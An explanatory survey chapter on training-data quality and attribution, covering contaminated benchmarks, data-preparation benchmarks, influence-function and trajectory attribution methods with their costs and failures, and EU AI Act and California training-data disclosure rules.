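Broken tasks do more damage when models can pass them for reasons other than skill. For example, a test might accept only a function name that the problem never mentions. A model that writes its own solution will almost certainly fail, but one that has seen the published solution can pass. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks and 20 of this kind. Training on one dataset produces a model that solves 40 sound tasks and no broken ones. A second dataset contains some of the published solutions, and the resulting model solves 36 sound tasks and 8 broken ones. The second model scores 44 to the first model's 40, although it is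 worse at programming. Running more seeds wouldn't correct this, because the error favours the second dataset every time.

### Testing how well models prepare data

Developers now use language models to turn books and other sources into training examples. *DataPrep-Bench* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, July 2026) tests methods for doing this by training models on the examples they produce. It compares 12 methods, each used to turn the same sources from six domains into question-and-answer pairs. Some methods follow a fixed series of steps, some give a model such as GPT-5.2 a single prompt, and others use an agent that works through the material in stages.

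The researchers fine-tuned two open models on each set of pairs together with Dolly-15k, a general collection of instructions. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on Dolly-15k alone. These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Domain | Dolly-15k alone | With added pairs (range over 12 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 67.1 | 47.4–52.9 |
| Mathematics | 11.7 | 5.8–11.0 |
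| Science | 13.2 | 3.1–9.3 |
| Law | 69.5 | 69.8–76.4 |
| Medicine | 20.4 | 29.9–36.1 |
| Finance | 15.1 | 27.4–36.5 |

Every method lowered the score in three domains and raised it in the other three. Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that adding such data often hurts, but for this model the domain mattered more than the method. In finance, their table shows a gain of 21.4 points for a rival method, DataFlow-Skill, and 19.1 for their own, although they write that their own gained the most.

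The model being trained also mattered. All 12 sets of finance questions helped Llama, but ten of them made Qwen2.5-7B worse. Qwen had scored 57.8 in finance with Dolly-15k alone, so it had much less to gain. No single number can therefore measure a dataset's usefulness for every model. The comparison of methods also isn't fully controlled, because the number of pairs wasn't fixed across methods.

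The benchmark's other half tests whether a score can predict such results without training. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 8 to 14 public datasets per domain and calculated how well 18 automatic scores correlated with the outcomes. Many scores, including several popular measures of quality and diversity, correlated positively in some cases and negatively in others, so a developer who relied on one of them would sometimes have chosen the worse data.

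The most reliable score was their own, the Distributional Alignment Score. It turns texts into embeddings and measures how far a candidate dataset A is from a trusted dataset B in the same domain:

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

Here k is the similarity of two texts, a and a′ come from A, and b and b′ come from B. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each dataset and 0.5 between the two, MMD² is 0.2. Identical datasets would give 0. The score is −MMD, so higher is better.

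Its average correlation with the training results was 0.86 in mathematics, 0.77 in medicine and 0.72 in science, but it was weak in finance and law. The high figures may partly reflect an easy task. Most of the candidate datasets for each of these domains were about other subjects, so a score could correlate well just by ranking mathematics data highly for mathematics, for example. Choosing between two good mathematics datasets is harder, and the benchmark provides little evidence about that because the candidates included only three.

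The weak results in finance and law are also hard to explain. Liang and colleagues partly attribute them to the candidate datasets, since only one of eight was from the right domain. But the medical candidates had the same imbalance, and the score worked well there. With eight datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and a single unusual dataset can change the correlation a lot.

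## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

Training-data attribution tries to identify the documents that led a model to a particular answer. It scores each training document by how much it contributed to a chosen behaviour, such as answering "Austin" to the question about Dallas, or insulting the user. Comparing whole datasets can show which corpus produces the better model, but it can't identify these documents.

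### Documents that cause an output and documents that support it

A document contributed to a behaviour if the behaviour would have been different without it. Let f be a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's loss on the answer "Austin". The effect of a document z is then

f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters after training on the whole corpus, and θ₋z for the parameters after training again without z. This second run is a case of counterfactual retraining. Two runs on identical data also differ by chance, so the effect has to be an average over several runs.

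Documents that support an output are much easier to find than documents that influenced it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training corpus of the institute's open models for passages that match an output word for word. This helps a reader check a claim or notice copied text, but a match doesn't show that the passage affected the model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for causes contributive attribution and the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution.

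Looking for the training documents that support a model's answer and looking for those whose removal would change it can give very different results. If forty pages in a corpus say that Austin is the capital of Texas, each of them supports that answer, but removing any one would probably change nothing. Removing a page that never mentions Austin could have a larger effect if the model learned from it how to answer questions about capitals.

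Matlin and colleagues also distinguish three changes to the data: removing a document, giving it slightly more or less weight, and replacing the whole mixture. They warn that an estimate of one change's effect doesn't justify a claim about another's. The best-known methods estimate the effect of a tiny change in weight, but most people who use them want to know the effect of removing a document.

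For a corpus of ten billion documents, measuring the exact effect of removing each document would take at least ten billion training runs. Researchers therefore estimate these effects and retrain only to check a few of the estimates.

### The influence function

The influence function is an old tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. To derive it, give document z a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), where J is the average loss over the corpus and L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

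∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

The best θ depends on ε. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. By the chain rule, the loss on a query q (the output to be explained) changes at the rate −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). In a corpus of N documents, each has weight 1/N, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. The estimated effect of removal is therefore

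L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that the model would predict the answer less well without z, so z helped.

The document's gradient, on the right, describes how training on z changes the parameters. The query's gradient, on the left, describes which parameter changes would affect the answer. If the two are unrelated, the score is zero.

The inverse Hessian adjusts the score for the rest of the corpus. Where the loss curves steeply, changing a parameter would sharply raise the loss on other documents, so z has little effect on that parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and both gradients are (1, 1). Each parameter would contribute 1 to the score without the inverse Hessian, but with it the first contributes 0.01 and the second still contributes 1.

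In a very simple model, the estimate is close to the true change. Suppose the corpus is 100 numbers with an average of 3, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets the single parameter θ to 3, and H is 1. One of the numbers is 13, and its gradient is 3 − 13 = −10. The query is the number 2, and its gradient is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 13 changes the query loss by −10/100, or −0.10. Actually removing it lowers θ to 2.90 and the query loss from 0.500 to 0.404, a change of −0.096.

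### What goes wrong in large models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, write that these assumptions rarely hold in modern deep learning. Developers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling. The loss is also almost flat in some directions, which makes the inverse Hessian very large there, and curves downwards in others, which gives it the wrong sign. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant to the curvature, but the scores then depend on that constant.

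The formula also scores each document separately. It could correctly give each of the forty pages about Austin a score near zero, and the sum of those scores would still badly underestimate the effect of removing all forty.

The Hessian is also too large to store or invert. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and ignores all interactions between layers. It describes each layer's curvature with two matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two matrices together have 34 million. Software can invert the two matrices separately.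 EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature along the directions they define.

TRAK instead multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then estimates the curvature from the shortened gradients. The random error in a dot product is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions kept, so keeping too few can hide small differences between documents.

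Trajectory methods drop the assumption that training has finished and follow the run step by step. If the model read z at step s, the estimated effect on the query at the end of training is

η_s ∇L(q, θ_end)ᵀ [∏ (I − η_t H_t)] ∇L(z, θ_s)

where I is the identity matrix and the product runs over all later steps t. Each later step passes on the change that z caused, multiplied by I − η_t H_t. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, a step preserves 80 percent of the change, so about 11 percent is left after ten steps. In a flat direction, the change persists. TracIn, an early and simpler method, leaves out the product and adds up the dot products of the two gradients at a few saved checkpoints, weighted by the step sizes.

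### What attribution costs

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, recorded how long several methods took on one A100 processor. They scored documents of up to about 300 tokens for 200 queries, using only the 130 million parameters they had fine-tuned in a model with 4 billion:

| Method | 500 documents | 5,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4.8 hours | 39 hours |
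| TracIn | 3.2 hours | 28 hours |
| TRAK | 0.3 hours | 2.7 hours |
| BM25 (word matching) | seconds | seconds |

The EK-FAC times include computing scores for every token and running two simpler methods, so EK-FAC alone would be faster. But the running time of every gradient method grew roughly in proportion to the number of documents. At the rate in the table, the EK-FAC job would take nearly 9,000 years on one processor for ten billion documents.

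Storage is also a problem. At two bytes per number, one document's full gradient takes 260 megabytes in this setting, so gradients for ten billion documents would take 2.6 exabytes. TRAK usually projects each gradient to 4,000 numbers, which reduces the total to a manageable 80 terabytes.

Better software has made model size less of an obstacle. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that can store a layer's gradient as two thin tables, each with one column per token, and multiply them only when that saves work. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and a 512-token text, the tables hold a quarter as many numbers as the full gradient. The program was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest rival and ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors. Each of these speed tests covered only 512 training sequences, however, so corpus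 size remains the harder problem. Outsiders often can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data at all, because most developers don't release their corpora.

### A benchmark with known sources

In a real corpus, nobody knows which documents taught the model a fact. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on facts they had invented. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents about each function in seven styles, such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a set of software tests. The researchers then asked the model for the function's output, using a sentence that appeared in none of these documents.

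The score is recall. If N documents in the corpus describe the function, recall is the share of them that rank in the top N. With 50 functions, a random ranking would score 0.02.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Part of TRAK's collapse comes from its narrow projection. With 126,976 dimensions instead of 4,000, its recall still fell, but only from 0.97 to 0.51. The number of times the model read each document also changed along with the number of documents, from 200 times with one document per fact to 4 times with fifty, because the researchers kept the number of training steps roughly constant.

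BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It did so well because each function's name appeared only in that function's documents. The researchers accept that this shortcut is a weakness of the benchmark. Matching words would be much less useful for explaining why a chatbot flatters its users.

They also added distractors, one-line documents that had the same form as the question and gave the same value for a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06, while BM25's still averaged 0.96. In a second task, the model learned rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase with a red strap to the "Birch" queue. No gradient method in the main comparison scored above 0.32 on this task.

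### How averaging dilutes the evidence

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how these methods score a document. A 240-token document may state the fact in only a few tokens, but its score averages over all 240, an effect the researchers call dilution.

The usual training loss, −log p, also called cross-entropy, makes this worse. Its derivative with respect to the token's probability p is −1/p. The negative log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)), and its derivative is −1/(p(1 − p)). The first is the second multiplied by 1 − p, so for the parameters

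∇L_cross-entropy = (1 − p) ∇L_log-odds

Cross-entropy scales a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. A model that has learned a fact well assigns high probability to the tokens that state it, so the most relevant tokens contribute almost nothing to the score. A token predicted with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1 percent of its gradient, while an arbitrary name predicted with a probability of 0.3 keeps 70 percent.

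The researchers computed the documents' gradients with the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one test with distractors, a simple dot product of gradients found 1 percent of the true documents without these changes. Averaging only the top ten scores raised this to 30 percent, using the log-odds loss raised it to 35 percent, and doing both raised it to 100 percent. For EK-FAC, the two changes together raised average recall from 0.59 to 1.00 without distractors, from 0.06 to 1.00 with distractors, and from 0.19 to 0.55 on the sorting rules. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

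The distractors show how a confidence factor can distort a ranking. TRAK already uses log-odds, but then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was below 0.01 for the true documents, which the model had nearly memorised, but almost 0.2 for the distractors, so the distractors rose to the top of the ranking.

These impressive gains came in a favourable setting. Each fact had only one possible source, every answer was a single token, and the largest corpus had about 630,000 tokens from a single task. In pretraining, the same fact appears in many forms across trillions of tokens, and a model combines facts from different documents and overwrites some of what it learned early on. The benchmark can't show whether attribution works under those conditions. Fine-tuning also damaged the tested models, whose scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version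 of MMLU, fell from 49.5 percent to between 19.7 and 33.9 percent. In real use, there would also be no known answers to help choose how many top tokens to count.

### When the stated sources aren't the causes

High recall shows that a method finds the documents that state a fact. To test whether the documents it finds are the ones the model needed, Yu and colleagues turned to FTRACE-TREX, an older collection of 1.56 million training examples based on sentences from encyclopedia abstracts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it had learned. According to the dataset's annotations, 11,522 training examples stated these facts. The researchers removed the same number of examples in several ways, retrained the model, and measured how many percentage points its accuracy on the 50 facts fell:

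| Examples removed | Original score | With log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| highest-ranked by EK-FAC | 30 | 44 |
| highest-ranked by TRAK | 8 | 40 |
| highest-ranked by the dot product of gradients | 7 | 22 |
| highest-ranked by BM25 | 15 | – |
| all that stated the facts | 9 | – |

Removing every annotated source did little harm, probably in part because mT5's pretraining data already contained many of these facts and fine-tuning mainly taught it how to express them. BM25's selection included 76 percent of the annotated sources, while EK-FAC's included at most 28 percent. Yet removing EK-FAC's selection did far more damage, so recall of annotated sources was a poor guide to which method better identified the examples the model depended on.

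The gradient methods succeeded partly by removing something more general than the 50 chosen facts. With log-odds, removing the examples they selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points, apparently because some of those examples taught the form of the answer. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts still fell about three times as much. Keeping only the top ten tokens, which had helped a lot on CATT, made little difference here.

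### Tracing toxic language

Attribution is harder for a diffuse behaviour such as toxicity. In *IF-Guide* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that made it produce toxic language. Matlin and colleagues report that removing the top-ranked 10 percent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half of them reduced it by 33 percent, but also worsened the model's perplexity by 21 percent and its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 13 percent.

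Some documents scored highly because they shared common words such as "the" and "of" with the toxic test prompts. Others were harmless texts with one or two tokens that happened to score extremely high. Only a third group contained toxic passages. Removing the top-ranked documents therefore discarded a lot of ordinary text and left toxic sentences in otherwise harmless pages.

Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens by subtracting each token's influence on non-toxic text from its influence on toxic text. For example, if "the" scores 5 on both, the difference is 0, while an insult that scores 4 on toxic text and 0 on non-toxic text has a difference of 4. To exclude isolated outliers, they selected places where tokens in the top 1 percent occurred close together. They also included one neighbouring token on each side, which brought the selection to 2 percent of the corpus. During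 a new pretraining run, they penalised the model for learning to predict these tokens.

This reduced toxicity on unseen prompts by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, while the text stayed about as fluent as before. The token selection from the small model also worked for the larger ones, so developers wouldn't have to repeat that compute-intensive step at each size.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of finer scoring, because penalising a token is a stronger intervention than leaving it out. Matlin and colleagues also point out that all the models trained on the same slice of text, so the experiment didn't test whether the finding holds for another corpus. They add that it didn't establish whether the method beats a low-compute classifier for toxic tokens once the compute for EK-FAC is included.

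### Editing influential examples instead of deleting them

Deletion has also had disappointing results in fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Some of these examples supposedly encouraged abstention and others supposedly discouraged it. They then deleted the examples or doubled their weight, and retrained the models with the data in the same order.

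The effects were weak, and some were the opposite of what the scores predicted. In the earlier experiment with risky financial advice, too, removing examples by estimated influence was barely better than removing them at random.

Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but replaced the responses. Abstention rose clearly when the new responses were refusals to answer, and fell when they were attempts to answer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect. The influence scores were therefore useful for locating examples where a change could affect abstention, although they didn't reliably predict the effect of deletion. Developers can reasonably use them to choose which examples to rewrite, but these results don't show that the original examples caused the behaviour.

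### Errors that build up over training

Deng and colleagues found that most trajectory methods don't accurately follow the actual training run, though doing so is their expected advantage. The formula these methods use for later steps assumes plain gradient descent, while most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter and carries part of earlier steps forward. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with the true effect of leaving one example out of one step. For GPT-2 at a middling learning rate, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.43 to 0.83. For Llama 3.2-1B, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

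The remaining error comes mostly from treating the effect of each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of later steps, so estimates tend to be worst for examples used early in training.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how far back a trajectory method can reach. They trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and applied MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of the real optimiser. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the running gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Even the lower rate multiplies it by about 10⁵³, beyond the range of the usual number formats, and 45 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but when the researchers removed subsets of the data and retrained, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only about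 0.2.

Over 100 steps from a saved checkpoint of the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. MAGIC can therefore explain a short stretch of training very well, but no one has shown that it can explain a whole pretraining run.

A ranking that is right for one run can also be wrong for the next. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text correlated with the old one at less than 0.1. Which blocks mattered seems to depend largely on what the model had already learned when it was trained on them. If so, a claim that a particular document caused a behaviour is true of one trained model and might not hold if the developer trained the model again.

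Patterns among kinds of data were more stable. Whatever the seed, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up more than twice their normal share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The researchers then resumed training from a point where the model had just begun to solve the test problems. It solved 148 of 200 when random data was removed, but none when all worked examples were removed. This result overstates the importance of worked examples for learning arithmetic, because they were the only data in the same format as the test.

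### Whether the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring documents on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, separate embedding models or shared words. Methods often agreed moderately when they used the same kind of information, but agreed little otherwise. The rankings from gradients and from embeddings had almost no correlation.

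Schoenegger and Roth are more optimistic about a second measure, for which they trained a small regression to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents another method would rank higher. The regression predicted well between gradient methods, even for pairs of methods whose full rankings had almost no correlation on average. However, they fitted a separate regression for each output, and each one could learn to reverse the order. Good predictions with an average correlation near zero probably mean that two methods agree on some outputs and give roughly opposite rankings on others. That would be a serious problem for anyone who needs to know whether a document helped or harmed.

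The study had no true effects to compare the methods against, so it can't show which one is right. But it does show, as Schoenegger and Roth point out, that in a dispute over whose data shaped a model, each side could choose the method that favours its case.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

Matlin and colleagues separate five claims that people often run together when they report an attribution result:

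| Claim | Evidence it needs | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These documents contributed to the behaviour. | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the documents would be useful in later training |
| This property explains their contribution. | A reading of the documents that also considers rival explanations, such as shared wording | Whether the model really depended on the property |
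| The relationship holds in new cases. | Predictions checked on evidence that played no part in making them | What changing the training data would do |
| Changing the data in this way helps. | A controlled comparison that also measures side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's computation in this way. | A separately tested account that connects data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to use next |

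The claims don't have to come in this order. In the toxicity study, penalising tokens worked, which supports the fourth claim for that corpus. The penalty would have worked just as well even if the researchers had been wrong about why those tokens mattered.

The fifth claim connects attribution to research on circuits. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Jianhui Chen, Luo and Pan trace interpretable units inside a language model to training data. They can use influence functions for this because the derivation works for any quantity f that changes smoothly with the parameters. Instead of the query loss, f could measure how strongly an induction head continues a repeated pattern. The score then estimates how much each document strengthened the head. This score has all the weaknesses of other influence scores and also depends on identifying the unit correctly. The most direct check is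 to retrain without the top-ranked documents and see whether the unit still forms.

Matlin and colleagues want developers to use attribution to find properties of good training data, such as a format or a kind of explanation, and turn them into rules for choosing new data. These properties can be tested on other corpora, whereas a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. They report no experiments of their own, but they say their position fails if rules found through attribution don't beat perplexity filters or quality classifiers on a new corpus with the same total computation, including the computation spent finding the rules.

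This test is demanding and fair, because a developer could use the same computation for more training or for trying out mixtures. But it only tests attribution as a way to choose data. An engineer who wants to know why a model answers English questions in Russian needs to find a few faulty examples once, and attribution could be worth the computation for that purpose even if it never improves a filter.

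## What outside assessors can see and require

Anthropic's engineers could examine the activations and training data of the model that answered English prompts in Russian. A customer with the same problem would have had only the answers. The methods an assessor can use depend largely on what the developer shares:

| What the assessor has | What it makes possible | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
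| Outputs | benchmarks, edited prompts, planted hints | anyone with an account |
| Token probabilities | finer scores for parts of the input, simple tests of whether the model trained on a text | some paying customers; anyone, for open-weight models |
| Parameters and activations | gradients, probes, patching, sparse autoencoders | the developer; anyone, for open-weight models |
| Training corpus | counts, duplicate searches, samples, contamination checks | the developer; anyone, for fully open models |
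| All of these and a lot of computation | training-data attribution, retraining, data ablations | mainly the developer |

A bank that rents a closed model can learn quite a lot about it from outputs alone. It can change one entry on a loan application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. The applicant sees only one decision and can't run this test.

A regulator can demand more. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model (roughly the Act's term for a foundation model). It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

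### Documenting a dataset

People who can't read a corpus have to rely on the developer's description of it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on those that come with electronic components. The dataset's makers answer a fixed list of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. Google researchers later proposed data cards, which are structured summaries for readers with different levels of expertise.

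Datasheets work best for data that someone collected for a purpose. The makers of a set of 5,000 X-rays can name the hospitals and the machines, but nobody knows who wrote most of the pages in a web corpus. The developer can still describe the crawler and the filters. For example, if an assessor learns that the developer kept only pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored highly, she can expect a lot of science and little everyday conversation.

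Many developers write no documentation unless they have to. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of the Hugging Face platform in which only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, a document that describes the model.

The ISO/IEC 5259 standards cover data quality for machine learning. One part defines measures of properties such as accuracy, completeness and balance, which suit tables well. If 300 of 10,000 customer records lack a date of birth, that column is 97 percent complete. But a web page has no fixed fields, and nobody can say whether a corpus is representative without knowing whom or what it should represent. The parts on managing data fit web corpora better, because any developer can record who approved a filter, what it removed and how they tested it, though a developer who does this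 carefully can still produce a poor corpus.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The third edition, from December 2025, covered 13 companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Companies also reported little about the overlap between training and test data, so readers can't tell how much contamination raised the benchmark scores.

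The fall in the average score to 41 may exaggerate how much disclosure declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. Under the stricter indicators, a company could have disclosed as much as the year before and received a lower score. The index also measures disclosure rather than quality, so a company that disclosed poor training data would score better than one that kept excellent data secret.

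In 2024, the Open Data Institute had already found little public documentation of the data used in AI systems that had caused public concern. Explainability is even harder to track over time because there is no standardised data on it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act sets its most detailed data requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. Developers must also check the data for biases and gaps.

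Tying these duties to a system's purpose makes them workable for a pedestrian detector, but they are harder to apply when a company builds a credit-scoring system on a rented language model. The company can check the examples it used for fine-tuning, but not a pretraining corpus that the model's developer keeps secret. It's also unclear how far Article 10 applies to that corpus.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The system must come with instructions that describe its accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, give information for explaining its output. The article doesn't prescribe an explanation method or a test of faithfulness, so a company could probably satisfy it with explanations that are plausible but wrong.

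Article 86 gives people affected by decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, someone whose loan application is rejected on this basis can ask the bank for such an explanation, but has no right to an account of the model's internal computation.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 86 relies on the same classification of high-risk systems, so applicants may not be able to use it before then either.

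### The public summary of training content

The duties for general-purpose models came first. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required their developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, even for open-source models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, including post-training. Developers must:

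- choose one of three size ranges for each type of content (for text, less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion);
- name every public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type;
- list the top 10 percent of scraped internet domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies;
- state whether they used licensed data, users' data or AI-generated data, and name any models on the market that generated it;
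- describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000. Developers don't have to give the proportions of their sources or list individual works. The section on illegal content excludes data selection meant to improve the model's capability. A complete summary can therefore leave out information about quality filters, duplicates, error rates and contamination with benchmark questions, which is most of what an assessor of data quality would look for.

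Article 53 also requires developers to record some of this in technical documentation, which covers how they obtained, selected and cleaned the data. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can request the documentation. Companies that build on the model are entitled to some of the information, but the public isn't entitled to any of it.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a summary can contain. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, and it doesn't identify the snapshots, which matters because the amount of spam in Common Crawl's Chinese pages varied widely between them. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. OpenAI also says the collection of its crawled data began around March 2013, more than two years before the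 company existed, but doesn't explain why.

OpenAI is more specific about synthetic data. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources, and states that Astra isn't a modification of an earlier model. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that hidden traits pass mainly between models that started from the same parameters, so this would be somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it doesn't name, so an assessor can't judge how closely they are related to Astra.

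### Grading the summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort and two colleagues searched for summaries and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 2 December, the web page *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. The page comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which includes two of the three researchers.

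The researchers grade each summary with up to 242 checks. They give each check 0, 0.5 or 1 point, weight it by importance, and average the results into one grade for transparency and one for usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
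| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

Small and open developers got most of the best grades. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) found that no developer named the specific websites it crawled. The summaries were also hard to find, and many used vague wording, such as a statement that a company "may" filter illegal content.

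A low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers count optional fields as mandatory. Readers may also learn little from a document that earns a high grade. Bria AI, which trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, scored well partly because the template requires little information about such data. The grades apply only to the documents, so a developer could earn an A for accurately describing a very poor corpus.

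### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of the requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Such requests come before any formal investigation, so receiving one doesn't mean that a company has broken the rules. But a company can be fined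 for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

Members of the public have less power. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and insiders can report anonymously. A novelist who thinks a summary is inadequate has neither option. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office doesn't check whether a particular work was in the training data.

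### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the sources, the collection dates, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, which is more relevant to data quality than most of the EU template. But they can answer in general terms and don't have to report how well the cleaning worked.

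*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, reported by July that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. This doesn't show how informative their disclosures are.

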